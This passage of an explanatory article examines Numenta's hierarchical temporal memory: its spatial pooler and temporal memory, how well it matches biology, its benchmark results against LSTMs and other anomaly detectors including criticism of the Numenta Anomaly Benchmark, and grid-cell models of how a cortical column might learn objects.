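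Only the winning mini-columns learn. Their synapses from active bits gain 0.1 in permanence, and those from inactive bits lose 0.02. A synapse at 0.45 would connect after one win with its input bit active, which raises it to 0.55, and disconnect after three wins with the bit inactive. This is a version of Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between cells that are active together. It makes each winning mini-column respond more reliably when a similar input returns.

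Left alone, a few lucky mini-columns would win most of the time and others never. The spatial pooler prevents this with boosting, which multiplies each overlap by a factor that depends on how often the mini-column has won recently:

boost = e^(−*β* × (own activity − average activity of neighbours))

Cui and colleagues set *β* to 100. If a mini-column has never been active and its neighbours have been active 2 per cent of the time, its boost is e², or about 7.4, so an overlap of 10 counts as 74. If it has been active 4 per cent of the time instead, its boost is about 0.14, and an overlap of 10 counts as 1.4.

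The spatial pooler mostly worked as designed in simulations by Cui and colleagues. They gave 1,024 mini-columns a hundred random inputs whose density ranged from 2 to 20 per cent, and the output density stayed close to 2 per cent. Before learning, about 30 per cent of the mini-columns never responded to any input, but after learning almost all of them contributed to the output. After presenting the inputs 40 times, the researchers could change 40 per cent of the active bits without altering the output. They also destroyed a block of 121 mini-columns to imitate a stroke, and neighbouring mini-columns gradually took over part of the lost territory.

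Boosting mattered more than the learning rule when Cui and colleagues used the spatial pooler in a system that predicted demand for New York taxis. Learning without boosting did about as well as leaving the synapses at their random starting values. But boosting can also make the spatial pooler forget. When the researchers switched to a completely new set of inputs, it adapted by reassigning its mini-columns and forgot the old set. Numenta presents continuous learning as one of HTM's main strengths, but this part of the system, at least, learns new things partly by overwriting old ones.

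### The temporal memory

The spatial pooler activates the same 40 mini-columns for a given letter or note, whatever came before it. The temporal memory keeps track of what came before, which it can do because each mini-column contains several cells. Hawkins and Ahmad simulated 2,048 mini-columns of 32 cells each, or 65,536 cells in all.

At each step, the temporal memory activates cells in the 40 winning mini-columns. If a mini-column contains predicted cells, only those become active. Hawkins and Ahmad suggest that in the brain the predicted cells would fire first and silence the others through fast inhibition. If a mini-column contains no predicted cells, all 32 of its cells become active, which HTM researchers call bursting. A fully expected input therefore activates about 40 cells, and a completely unexpected one activates 1,280.

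To prepare for the next step, the algorithm then counts each segment's connected synapses from the cells that have just become active. If any segment's count exceeds a threshold of around 15, its cell enters the predicted state. Many cells may do so at once, and together they form a union of all the network's predictions.

Hawkins and Ahmad illustrate the scheme with two sequences, ABCD and XBCY, in which each letter stands for a sparse pattern of mini-columns. After ABC the network should predict D, and after XBC it should predict Y. The last letter is C in both cases, so the network must represent C differently depending on whether the sequence began with A or X.

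The first time B follows A, nothing has predicted it, so B's 40 mini-columns burst. The algorithm picks one cell in each and grows a segment on it, with synapses from cells that were active for A. Hawkins and Ahmad label these 40 cells B′. When B later follows X, the segments on B′ do not respond, because A and X share hardly any active cells. B's mini-columns burst again, and the algorithm picks a new set of cells, B″. Since it chooses at random among the 32 cells in each mini-column, B′ and B″ will share only about one cell.

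B′ and B″ therefore lie in the same mini-columns but share almost no cells. A segment that has learned to recognise B′ needs about 15 active synapses and would get roughly one from B″. As the sequences repeat, one set of cells in C's mini-columns (C′) learns to follow B′ and another (C″) learns to follow B″. C′ then predicts D, and C″ predicts Y. The cells that represent each letter depend on all the letters before it, so the network can keep the sequences apart even when they differed many steps earlier.

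If the network receives B and C with nothing before them, B's mini-columns burst. The active cells include both B′ and B″, so the network predicts both C′ and C″. When C arrives, both sets fire and the network predicts both D and Y, because either could come next. The next letter shows which sequence it is. If Y follows ABC, its mini-columns burst, and the jump in activity signals something unusual. Numenta used this signal to look for anomalies in streams of data.

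If a cell was predicted and then became active, the algorithm strengthens the segment that predicted it by raising the permanence of the synapses that were active and lowering that of the others. When a mini-column bursts, the algorithm chooses the cell whose segment came closest to matching the previous pattern and strengthens that segment, or grows a new one if none came close. If a segment made a wrong prediction, its synapses lose a very small amount of permanence. A synapse may take several repetitions to reach the threshold, so one chance event is unlikely to change the predictions, and well-practised sequences take longer to forget.

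With one cell chosen from 32 in each of 40 mini-columns, the network can represent a single input in 32⁴⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, ways. The number of transitions it can store is limited by its number of segments. If each of the 65,536 cells can recognise 200 patterns, one per segment, the network has about 13 million segments. Each transition from one input to the next uses a segment on each of 40 cells, so the network can store roughly 320,000 transitions.

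Hawkins and Ahmad tested the network on an artificial stream that mixed random elements with six-element sequences such as XABCDE and YABCFG, so that even a perfect predictor would be right only half the time. The network reached that maximum after about 2,500 elements, whereas a version with only one cell in each mini-column, which could not remember context, reached about 33 per cent. When they changed the sequences, accuracy fell and then recovered. Killing 40 per cent of the cells made almost no difference. These results show that the mechanism does what its designers claim on data they made to suit it, but they don't show how it compares with other methods on messier data.

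### Which parts are biology?

The HTM neuron is the part of the system best supported by biology. Physiologists have observed the dendritic spikes it relies on, and some experiments have found that activity in the cortex becomes sparser when input is predictable, as it should if predicted cells silence their neighbours. Hawkins and Ahmad interpret the raised voltage as a prediction, but other researchers have suggested that active dendrites adjust how sensitive a neuron is, or help activity travel through a network.

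The model simplifies much else. Its cells are either on or off, and its synapses are either connected or not. Hawkins and Ahmad justify this by arguing that real synapses are unreliable, so no theory of the cortex can depend on their exact strengths. They simulate inhibition by selecting the winners directly. Time passes in equal steps, so the network can learn that D follows C but not that it follows after half a second. This is a serious gap because the theory began with melodies, which depend on timing.

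The model leaves one problem with the mini-column unsolved. The cells in a mini-column must all be active together to learn the same input, but when a prediction is correct, one cell must silence the rest. Hawkins and Ahmad predict that a mechanism switches between the two conditions, but have no specific proposal for it. They point out that the model needs only small groups of cells with a shared input, which don't have to be the mini-columns that anatomists see.

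Other researchers have tried to close some of these gaps. *Sequence learning, prediction, and replay in networks of spiking neurons* describes HTM's learning rules as only partly related to known biological mechanisms. It rebuilds the temporal memory in continuous time, using neurons that send pulses and physically meaningful quantities, and the resulting network still learns context-dependent sequences. This is good evidence that the central idea does not depend on the simplest of Numenta's shortcuts. The theory in *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* extends HTM to working memory, so that it can connect events separated by long delays, and adds top-down attention and precise timing between columns.

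### No objective, and no working hierarchy

Each segment in HTM changes according to what happens at its own synapses, whether or not the change helps the system as a whole. Engineers train a deep network differently, by adjusting every connection to reduce a chosen objective, a single number that measures how badly the network is doing. Hawkins and Ahmad required HTM to learn locally, without a global objective, because this seemed truer to the brain. Local learning also allows the network to learn from a stream of data without storing it.

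The drawback is that the network has no signal for which features of its input matter. The first version was based on a model of probabilities, and *Generating Adaptive Behaviour within a Memory-Prediction Framework* describes that approach's only objective as accurate modelling. In the second version, researchers measure accuracy only afterwards. Cui and colleagues had to devise several measures to judge the spatial pooler, including how evenly it used its mini-columns and how well it resisted noise. They contrast it with earlier sparse-coding methods, which optimise an objective that combines sparseness with accurate reconstruction of the input. They also write that the exact formula for boosting is not critical and that they chose it for simplicity, whereas an objective would have given them a way to derive one.

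The temporal memory outputs a set of active cells, so Numenta's full system adds a small conventional classifier that translates them into a forecast, such as a number of taxi passengers. A person must also design the encoder at the input end. *A Two-Layer Self-Organizing Map with Vector Symbolic Architecture* lists this special encoding among HTM's disadvantages, along with slow adaptation to fast-changing data and a heavy computing load on ordinary processors.

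The missing hierarchy is more surprising, given the name. George and Hawkins used a tree of nodes in 2009. Hawkins and Ahmad simulated a single layer of cells in 2016, and *A New Hierarchical Temporal Memory Algorithm Based on Activation Intensity*, a later variation from outside Numenta, also illustrates HTM with a single region. Hawkins and Ahmad explain that steady feedback from a higher region to the apical dendrites could put the cells for a whole sequence into the predicted state, so that the network interpreted each new input as part of that sequence. But they left the apical synapses out of their simulation.

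These networks are also difficult to stack in practice. In *On Intelligence*, each region sends the region above it a constant name for a familiar sequence. But the temporal memory stores only transitions, and Hawkins and Ahmad say it has no representation of a sequence as a whole. Its active cells change with each new input, so a second network placed on top would receive input that changes as fast as the first one's.

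## How did hierarchical temporal memory compare with mainstream machine learning?

Numenta tested hierarchical temporal memory (HTM) mostly on streams of data such as server loads and taxi rides, where an algorithm that learns continuously should have an advantage. The main comparisons date from 2015 to 2017. HTM roughly matched the standard neural networks for sequences on one set of tasks, and it beat several commercial programs at detecting anomalies on a test Numenta had designed. It had little impact on work with images and language, which drew most of the attention in machine learning.

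### Artificial sequences

HTM's main rival was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which uses gates to control what it keeps from one step to the next. Engineers usually train an LSTM by running it over stored data many times and adjusting its connections to reduce its errors, whereas HTM learns from each item once and stores no data.

Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model*, compared HTM with mainstream algorithms on eight artificial sequences. To predict the last element of a sequence, an algorithm had to remember at least the first two. They put a random symbol, drawn from 50,000, after each sequence and did not mark where sequences began or ended. HTM learned to predict every ending. An LSTM that they retrained every 1,000 elements on the last 9,000 also did, but took longer. An extreme learning machine,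 a simple network in which only the output connections learn, never learned to predict every ending.

After 10,000 elements, the researchers swapped the endings of pairs of sequences. HTM recovered quickly, but the retrained LSTM was slow because its stored data still contained the old endings. An LSTM that adjusted its connections after every element also recovered quickly, although it had never reached perfect accuracy. HTM's advantage in this test therefore came partly from how the researchers trained the other models.

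In another test, each sequence had several possible endings. HTM learned to predict all of them, while the LSTM could predict two but not four. The researchers had represented each symbol for the LSTM as a list of 25 numbers, and the average of four such lists may not resemble any of them. They noted that giving each symbol its own output unit would solve the problem, but thought this impractical for large numbers of symbols. Language models now do this with vocabularies of 100,000 or more, so the weakness was less fundamental than it looked.

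HTM's accuracy fell to about 50 per cent when the researchers replaced one element inside each sequence with a random symbol, because an unexpected symbol wipes out the context the network has built up. A system that remembers only the latest element would score about the same. LSTMs did slightly better if the noise was there throughout training and worse if it began later. On the Reber grammar, a small set of rules for generating strings of letters, HTM scored 98.4 per cent and the LSTM 100 per cent.

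### Taxi demand in New York

Cui and colleagues then tested the models on real data, using half-hourly counts of New York taxi passengers to predict demand two and a half hours ahead. HTM's error was about the same as the LSTM's, and both did much better than an extreme learning machine, an echo state network (a randomly connected network with trained outputs) and ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method. The researchers tuned the neural networks by hand for this data set but gave HTM the same settings as in the artificial test. This counts in HTM's favour, because a company monitoring thousands of data streams can't tune a model for each one.

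They then altered the data from 1 April onward, cutting weekday passenger numbers by 20 per cent between 7 and 11 in the morning and raising them by 20 per cent between 9 and 11 at night. HTM's error returned to its earlier level in about two weeks, while the LSTM's stayed high for much longer.

Much of that delay probably came from the retraining scheme. Each week the researchers retrained the LSTMs on about the last 21, 62 or 125 days of data (1,000, 3,000 or 6,000 half hours). Two months after the change, an LSTM with the longest window would still have been training mostly on the old traffic. An LSTM that learned at every step had kept pace with HTM on the artificial sequences, but the taxi test did not include one. The LSTMs also had only 20 memory cells each, compared with HTM's 65,536 simulated neurons. The result shows that HTM could match a small LSTM on one stream of numbers without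 tuning, which was respectable for a young method.

### How HTM detects anomalies

Numenta's main practical use for HTM was finding unusual events in streams of data. Ahmad and Purdy (2016), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics*, explain how the detector works. At each step it compares the network's prediction with what arrived:

raw score = 1 − (active mini-columns that the network predicted ÷ all active mini-columns)

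If the network predicted 30 of the 40 active mini-columns, the raw score is 0.25. A noisy stream produces high raw scores all the time, so a second step compares the average of the last 10 scores with the average and standard deviation of the last 8,000. It raises an alarm if the recent average is more than roughly 4.3 standard deviations above the long-run average, which would happen less than once in 100,000 times under a normal distribution.

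Suppose the last ten scores average 0.32. In a stream whose scores usually average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, this is 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the detector raises an alarm. In a noisier stream with an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20, it is only 0.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the detector does not raise one.

### The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark

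*Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Lavin and Ahmad, 2015) introduced the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (NAB), a public test for real-time anomaly detectors. Its 58 files contain about 365,000 readings, including server loads, temperatures inside an industrial machine and activity on Twitter. Most of the data are real. People labelled the anomalies under written rules. A detector can use the first 15 per cent of each file to learn without being scored, and it must use the same settings for every file.

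Each anomaly has a window around it. The windows in a file together cover a tenth of its length, so a file of 4,000 readings with two anomalies has two windows of 200 readings. Only the first alarm in a window counts, and its value depends on how early it comes:

value = 2 / (1 + e^(5*y*)) − 1

Here *y* is −1 at the start of the window and 0 at the end. An alarm at the start scores 0.99, one halfway through scores 0.85, and one nine-tenths of the way through scores 0.24. A missed anomaly subtracts 1 point. In the standard version of the score, a false alarm subtracts up to 0.11, and less if it comes just after a window.

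The benchmark then rescales the total so that a detector that never raises an alarm gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100. For example, a detector tested on ten anomalies might catch seven halfway through their windows (+5.94), miss three (−3) and raise five false alarms far from any window (−0.55), for a total of 2.39. On the same data, a detector that raised no alarms would total −10 and a perfect one about 9.87. The example detector is therefore 12.39 points above the no-alarm total, out of a possible 19.87, which gives it a score of 62 out of 100.

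In the first results, from October 2015, HTM scored 64.7, while a detector from Twitter scored 47.1 and one from the online marketplace Etsy scored 35.7. Only HTM detected a subtle change in the industrial machine's temperature before the machine failed catastrophically. In another file, it issued its alert three hours before the others. Etsy's detector did best on a file in which a server's workload shifted permanently, because it adapted fastest to the new level.

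By November 2016 there were more competitors, some of them from a contest that Numenta had run that year. Numenta's scoreboard gave these results, with separate columns for users who particularly dislike false alarms or missed anomalies:

| Detector | False alarms cost more | Standard | Misses cost more |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTM | 63.1 | 70.1 | 74.3 |
| CAD OSE | 67.0 | 69.9 | 73.2 |
| KNN CAD | 43.4 | 58.0 | 64.8 |
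| Relative Entropy | 47.6 | 54.6 | 58.8 |
| HTM without its second step | 34.2 | 53.6 | 61.9 |
| Twitter | 33.6 | 47.1 | 53.5 |
| Windowed Gaussian | 20.9 | 39.6 | 47.4 |
| Etsy Skyline | 27.1 | 35.7 | 44.5 |
| Bayesian changepoint | 3.2 | 17.7 | 32.2 |
| Random alarms | 1.2 | 11.0 | 19.5 |

The contest entry CAD OSE practically tied with HTM and did better when false alarms were penalized more heavily. Without the second step, which compares recent scores with older ones, HTM falls from 70.1 to 53.6, below three of its rivals (fifth row). Ahmad and Purdy say this step would work with any method that outputs an anomaly score. A fairer comparison would have added it to the other detectors too, since it may explain most of HTM's lead.

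### Who set the test?

Numenta chose the data, wrote the labelling rules, designed the score and entered its own detector. The requirements were reasonable for monitoring servers, where nobody has time to adjust thousands of models, but they also matched what HTM was built to do. Ahmad, Lavin and colleagues (2017) argue in *Unsupervised real-time anomaly detection for streaming data* that streaming data drift over time and so favour algorithms that keep learning.

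The benchmark also lacks a hidden test set. For each detector, the software searches for the alarm threshold that gives the best score on the same data used for the ranking. This applies to every entrant, but Numenta could also refine its algorithm against the benchmark over many months. In Domino Data Lab's *Numenta Anomaly Benchmark*, Ahmad said that the benchmark had helped the company test and improve its algorithm. HTM's score rose by more than five points in about a year, and the gaps between leading detectors can be smaller than that. Volunteers' versions of HTM in other programming languages scored about 65 in 2016.

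Numenta published the data, the code and the results of detectors that came close to its own, which let outsiders find flaws.

### Wu and Keogh's criticism

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, criticized four popular collections of test data, from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and the research group behind the OMNI detector. They said that many of the problems were trivial, some files had far too many anomalies, some labels were wrong, and anomalies often came near the end of a file, where simply guessing the end would find them. They urged researchers to abandon all four collections.

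They called a problem trivial if one line of basic code could solve it. Their most thorough demonstration used Yahoo's data, where short formulas with settings chosen for each file solved 316 of 367 problems. They praised the variety of Numenta's data but said that one line of code could also solve most of its examples. They illustrated this with one of the artificial files and put more examples on a website, but did not say how many could be solved this way.

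Wu and Keogh's strongest evidence against Numenta's benchmark came from its taxi file, which covers July 2014 to January 2015. Numenta had labelled five anomalies: the New York marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh traced the marathon anomaly to the clocks going back on the same day. They also found at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, including Independence Day, Labor Day and protests after a grand jury declined to indict officers over the death of Eric Garner. A detector that found those other events but none of Numenta's five would look useless on this file, although it might be very good. They added that the benchmark's scoring was so hard to interpret that almost nobody used it.

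Numenta's users discussed the paper on the company's forum, in a thread also called *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*. One pointed out that a detector in Numenta's benchmark has to handle all 58 files with the same settings, so solving each file with a different line of code proves little. The scoreboard supports this objection, since the Windowed Gaussian, a simple method that compares each reading with recent ones, scored only 39.6 across the whole set. But the objection does not address the paper's criticism of the labels. Another user first dismissed the paper, but after corresponding with one of its authors and looking at the taxi data, he said he had been too harsh.

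Wu and Keogh also had an interest, since they were promoting their own collection of test data, and Keogh had helped develop one of the older, simpler methods that their paper compares favourably with deep learning. Their examples are easy to check, though, and *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) repeats their doubts in its survey of the available data. It also notes that their replacement collection is limited because each file tracks only one quantity.

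HTM no longer leads even on Numenta's benchmark. In a later copy of the scoreboard on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, a detector called ARTime is first with 74.9 and HTM has between 69.7 and 70.5. Developers updated the benchmark to Python 3 in 2019 but left out Numenta's detector, which they moved to a separate repository, according to Ecosyste.ms' *NAB-detectors*. As of May 2025, the last change to the main code that Ecosyste.ms had recorded was in December 2024. The scoreboard is the most recent ranking of HTM that is easy to find, but given the problems with the labels and the scoring, a gap of four or five points is weak evidence of which detector is better.

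### Images and language

In their comparison of HTM with LSTMs, Cui and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested HTM only on single numbers and categories. They did not know whether it could handle speech or video, where the raw data rarely repeat exactly, and they suggested combining it with deep networks.

HTM's difficulties started with its hand-written encoders. Numbers are easy to encode because nearby numbers can share bits, but nobody knows how to write rules that give two photographs of a cat many of the same bits and photographs of a dog different ones. Deep networks learn such features from examples. In 2012, one won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories, by a wide margin. HTM never produced a comparable result.

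Cortical.io, a company in Vienna that licensed Numenta's technology, developed a way to encode words as patterns of bits. Its method divides a large body of text into snippets and arranges them on a grid so that snippets on similar subjects lie close together. Each bit in a word's pattern corresponds to a position on the grid and is on if the word appears there, so "wolf" and "fox" share many bits. In a 2013 demonstration, developers trained HTM on short statements about what animals eat and then gave it "fox" and "eat". It predicted "rodent", although none of the training statements mentioned foxes. The word patterns probably explain most of this result, since they already captured the similarity between foxes and other hunters. Deep networks were learning similar relationships between words at about the same time, and they went on to translate text and write whole paragraphs.

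### Products and open-source software

Numenta's commercial product was Grok, which is unrelated to the xAI chatbot of the same name. It began as a general prediction service and became a tool for monitoring computer servers. Numenta later licensed it to an outside business, now known as Grokstream.

The company also built a program that watched share prices, trading volumes and Twitter. Ahmad and Purdy give examples from February 2016. A single spike in the trading of Facebook shares was normal, but the detector flagged two in a row. It also flagged unusual Twitter activity about a dividend cut, hours before the stock market opened and the share price fell sharply. The company selected these examples, so they don't show how often an alarm was useful. The system was practical to run, as each prediction took less than 10 milliseconds on a laptop, and one powerful server could follow about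 5,000 streams if each produced a reading every five minutes.

In 2013 Numenta released its research software, NuPIC, as open source. Volunteers rewrote it in Java and Clojure and ran their versions on the benchmark. Its AGPL licence may have discouraged companies, because it requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish the changes. Development slowed as Numenta turned to deep learning.

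Most of the continuing research on HTM concerns hardware and more realistic neurons. *Enhancing Biologically Inspired Hierarchical Temporal Memory with Hardware-Accelerated Reflex Memory* (2025) tries to speed up HTM's sequence memory, which needs many connections. *A Neuromorphic Model of Learning Meaningful Sequences with Long-Term Memory* (2025) rebuilds HTM with neurons that send pulses. *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) draws on a 2022 network of this kind and reports that the earlier network learned a sequence only if the gap between items matched the time a dendrite's prediction takes to fade.

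### Why did so few people use it?

In September 2011 somebody asked Hawkins how he knew whether changes to the model were improvements. He said that people in machine learning would judge the model only by how well it worked on practical problems, which remained to be seen, and that they would take notice if it solved one that nobody had solved before. None of the published tests involved such a problem. Companies could already forecast taxi demand with an LSTM and monitor their servers with any of several simpler programs.

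HTM's supporters can reply that it never had a fair chance. A small company and some volunteers developed it, while thousands of researchers worked on deep learning with far more computing power. LSTMs date from 1997 and took more than a decade to become widely used. HTM's scattered connections are also poorly suited to the graphics chips that made it possible to train large deep networks quickly.

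Lack of research effort explains part of HTM's limited success, but good results also attract effort. Deep networks drew researchers because they kept improving as engineers added data and computing power. HTM gave researchers less reason to expect such improvement. Because it learns without an overall objective, extra layers would not pick out the features that matter for a task, and more data would mostly give it more transitions to memorise. These limits, together with the hand-written encoders, explain why HTM was competitive on streams of single numbers, where a person can easily choose the features, but made no progress with photographs.

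The tests provide much less evidence about the brain. A correct model of one layer of cortex could make a poor forecasting tool, and HTM had no hierarchy in practice and no means of acting on the world. Hawkins came to think that movement was a large part of what HTM lacked. A fingertip feels a different sequence of sensations each time it takes a different path over a cup, so a memory for sequences alone can't learn the cup's shape.

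## How could a single cortical column learn a whole object?

According to the thousand-brains theory, a cortical column learns an object by storing each sensation together with its location on that object. It stores a cup as a set of pairs, such as a thin rounded edge at the top and a curved bar at the side, and these pairs stay the same whatever path the finger takes. Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui (2017) simulated such a column in *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure of the World*, but gave it the locations as input. Lewis, Purdy and colleagues (2019) then proposed, in *Locations in the Neocortex*, how a column could work out the locations from movement.

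The idea that a single column could learn a whole object departs from the usual account of perception, in which the first cortical regions detect simple features such as edges and only regions several steps higher recognise whole objects. A column receives input from only a small patch of skin or retina, but the patch moves, and within a few seconds it can cover an object many times its size.

### One fingertip on a coffee cup

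Suppose somebody reaches into a box and touches an object with one fingertip. She feels a smooth, curved, upright surface, which could be the side of a cup, a bowl or a bottle, and her finger could be in many places on each. She slides the finger up three centimetres and feels a thin rim. That rules out the bottle and every starting point too far down the cup or the bowl. She moves the finger round the rim and slightly down, and feels a curved bar that stands away from the surface, so the object must be the cup, the only one of the three with a handle there.

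Now that she knows it is a cup, she can predict what she will feel after any further movement. To predict that a fingertip will feel the rim, the brain must know where on the cup that fingertip will be after the movement. It must know this separately for every fingertip, since each one touches a different part. From this, Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the location signal has to be as fine-grained as the cortex's map of the skin, so each column in the touch regions probably computes its own. This is plausible but doesn't follow from the argument, because a higher region could keep a single model of the cup and send each column only a prediction of what it is about to feel.

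### The 2017 model

The simulated column has two layers of the neurons that Numenta developed for hierarchical temporal memory (HTM). The input layer has 2,400 cells in 150 mini-columns of 16, and each feature activates ten mini-columns. In HTM's sequence memory, which cell fires within a mini-column depends on what came before. Here it depends on the location, because the column learns connections between the cells that fire and the cells that represent the location. A single feature can therefore have about a trillion (16¹⁰) codes for different locations.

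The output layer has 4,096 cells, and about 40 of them represent each object. While the column is learning a cup, the same 40 cells stay active from one touch to the next and strengthen their connections from the active cells in the input layer. This gives the column a constant representation of the whole object, whereas the sequence memory had no constant representation of a whole sequence.

The column uses the same connections to recognise an object. The first touch activates the output cells of every known object that has the sensed feature at the sensed location. If the first touch fits objects A and B and the second fits B and C, the cells for B have support from both touches, and they silence the rest. The output layer can also send signals back to the input layer, which limits the column's predictions to features of the objects that still fit.

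Hawkins and colleagues taught the network up to 100 artificial objects, each with ten features drawn from a pool of between 5 and 30, so the objects shared many features. A single column eventually recognised every object, although in one run it needed 11 touches. Several columns that shared their guesses needed fewer. The single column did nearly as well as an ideal observer, a program that stores every pair of feature and location perfectly and compares them all. A version of the ideal observer that ignored location needed many more touches and could never tell some objects apart.

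In a separate test of capacity, the column recognised objects perfectly until it had learned about 400. Beyond that, each output cell had to respond to too many patterns, and unrelated ones began to set it off. With 400 objects and 40 cells for each, an output cell belongs on average to four objects and must recognise about 40 pairs. The researchers drew the features from a pool of 5,000, and 400 objects with ten features each use only 4,000, so a typical feature appeared on one object or none. The limit of 400 therefore applies to objects with little in common, which made the test easier. More cells raised the limit, and a real column has roughly 15 times as many as this one.

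The researchers also reset the output layer whenever they moved on to a new object during training, so the column never had to detect the change. More importantly, they gave the column each location as an arbitrary pattern of ten active bits out of 2,400. They wrote that they did not know how the cortex would produce such a signal.

These arbitrary patterns also make the noise tests less convincing. Recognition after 30 touches did not suffer when the researchers scrambled up to 20 per cent of the active bits in the sensory input, or up to 40 per cent in the location input. But a real finger makes a different kind of error, such as landing two millimetres from where the brain thinks it is. The theory requires neighbouring locations to have similar codes so that small errors do little harm. In the simulation their codes were unrelated, so a small error in position would have given the column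 a completely different location code.

### Where the location signal comes from

Lewis and colleagues replaced the ready-made locations with a layer of cells modelled on grid cells. The layer consists of modules. Within a module, all the cells have the same spacing and orientation, but each fires at different places, and the module's activity forms a small bump that moves across its cells as the finger moves. When the bump runs off one edge, it comes back on the opposite edge. Each module updates its bump by the rule

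new position = (old position + *M* × movement) mod 1

Here *M* converts the finger's movement into the module's scale and orientation, and "mod 1" drops whole laps. Suppose a module's pattern repeats every four centimetres and its bump is halfway along it. If the finger moves five centimetres in the direction of the pattern, the bump moves 1.25 laps, from 0.5 to 1.75, and ends at 0.75.

Several modules with different scales or orientations can together identify a location that one alone cannot, like the two repeating step-counts in the corridor. Ten modules that can each distinguish 25 positions have 25¹⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁴.

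The column uses this huge supply to give every object its own set of locations. When the column starts to learn an object, each module takes a random position, which movement then updates. The modules only have to learn to track movement once, because the same rule works on a cup and on a stapler. Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues (2019) based a general account of the neocortex on such cells in *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells*.

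### Two bars with the same parts

When the finger first touches an object, the column hasn't yet identified the object or where on it the finger has landed. It activates its representations of all the locations where it has sensed that feature before, shifts them together when the finger moves, and drops those that don't fit the next sensation. Roboticists use much the same method to locate a robot in a building it has already mapped. Lewis and colleagues showed how neurons might do this.

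For example, two metal bars could have the same three parts in different orders. From left to right, bar A has a ridge, a dent and a knob, while bar B has a dent, a ridge and a knob. Someone who felt every part of a bar without keeping track of where the parts were couldn't tell which bar it was.

Suppose the column has two modules, one that repeats every three positions and one that repeats every four. It happened to start at 0 and 0 when it learned bar A, and at 0 and 2 when it learned bar B. It has therefore stored these pairs:

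| Position | Feature on bar A | Location code | Feature on bar B | Location code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Ridge | 0, 0 | Dent | 0, 2 |
| Middle | Dent | 1, 1 | Ridge | 1, 3 |
| Right | Knob | 2, 2 | Knob | 2, 0 |

The finger touches a ridge. The column has stored a ridge at (0, 0) and (1, 3), so it activates both codes: 0 and 1 in the first module, and 0 and 3 in the second. The finger then moves one position to the right, and all the activity shifts by one. The first module now has 1 and 2 active, and the second has 1 and 0, because 3 wraps round to 0. The active codes now include (1, 1), where the column predicts a dent, and (2, 0), where it predicts a knob. The finger feels a knob, so the object is bar B and the finger is at its right-hand end. The column doesn't confuse this knob with the one on bar A, whose code has a 2 in the second module, because 2 isn't active there.

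The column could have reached the same answer by starting with the knob and moving left, even if it had never felt the parts in that order.

One weakness is that the modules do not record which of their active cells belong together. After the first touch in the example, their activity also contains the codes (0, 3) and (1, 0), which are not on either bar. This does no harm with two bars, but with hundreds of objects some of these accidental combinations will match real places on the wrong object.

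### How many objects could it learn?

Lewis and colleagues tested the network on artificial objects, each made of ten points on a four-by-four grid with a feature at every point. The network visited each point once to learn an object. It then visited the points in a random order to recognise the object, and failed if it had not settled on one location after four complete passes.

With 100 objects and only ten different features, an ideal observer usually needed three or four touches to identify an object. A network with ten modules of 40 × 40 cells almost matched it. With 30 × 30 cells per module, the network was slower but always succeeded eventually, and with 27 × 27 it often failed however many touches it had. A program that only noted which features it had felt often could not identify an object at all. That program was a weak baseline because it did not count how often each feature occurred,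 but as the two bars show, counting would not always have been enough.

A rough calculation shows why module size matters so much. If 100 objects with ten points each share ten features, each feature occurs in about 100 places. Sensing a feature then activates about 100 bumps in each module, each covering about five cells. If the bumps fall at random, they cover about half of a module with 27 × 27 cells. The network treats a location as possible if at least eight of its ten cells, one in each module, are active, so an unrelated location would pass by chance about once in 20 times. With modules of 40 × 40 cells, the same bumps cover only about a quarter of the cells, and an unrelated location would pass less than once in 1,000 times.

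The researchers defined capacity as the largest number of objects the network could store and still recognise 90 per cent of them. Capacity was in the hundreds, far below what 10¹⁴ location codes might suggest, because the network can represent only a limited number of possible locations at once, and it reaches that limit long before it uses up the codes. Capacity rose in proportion to the number of cells in each module and to the number of different features. Each extra module helped less than the one before, because a location needs only 80 per cent of its cells to be active. Once more than 80 per cent of the cells are active, adding modules cannot help.

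They also found, more generally, that the network recognises an object if at least one of its features is uncommon enough. With ten modules of 10 × 10 cells, a feature that occurred in about ten learned places was uncommon enough. After sensing that feature, the network could use more common ones to finish identifying the object. A column's capacity therefore depends heavily on what counts as a feature, which the researchers decided in advance in these simulations.

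### A similar model from London

Andrej Bicanski and Neil Burgess, neuroscientists at University College London, separately developed a related idea for vision. Their paper *A Computational Model of Visual Recognition Memory via Grid Cells* (2019), published a month before the one by Lewis and colleagues, offered a mechanism for moving the gaze from a nose to an eye, which *On Intelligence* had left unexplained. In their model, grid cells store the position of each feature in a picture. The model uses one feature to select a likely face, calculates the movement to where another feature of that face should be, and shifts its gaze there. A match adds to the evidence for that face, and after three mismatches the model starts again from a different feature.

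Bicanski and Burgess's model recognised 98 of the 99 photographs of faces, scenes and objects it had learned, mostly within four to six eye movements. It used real photographs and chose where to look next, whereas Numenta's network visited points at random. But it was tested on the same pictures it had learned. Bicanski and Burgess also relied on the known grid cells of the entorhinal cortex, and did not claim that every column has its own. Their model therefore supports the idea that grid cells could help to recognise objects, but not the thousand-brains theory in particular.

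### What the simulations leave out

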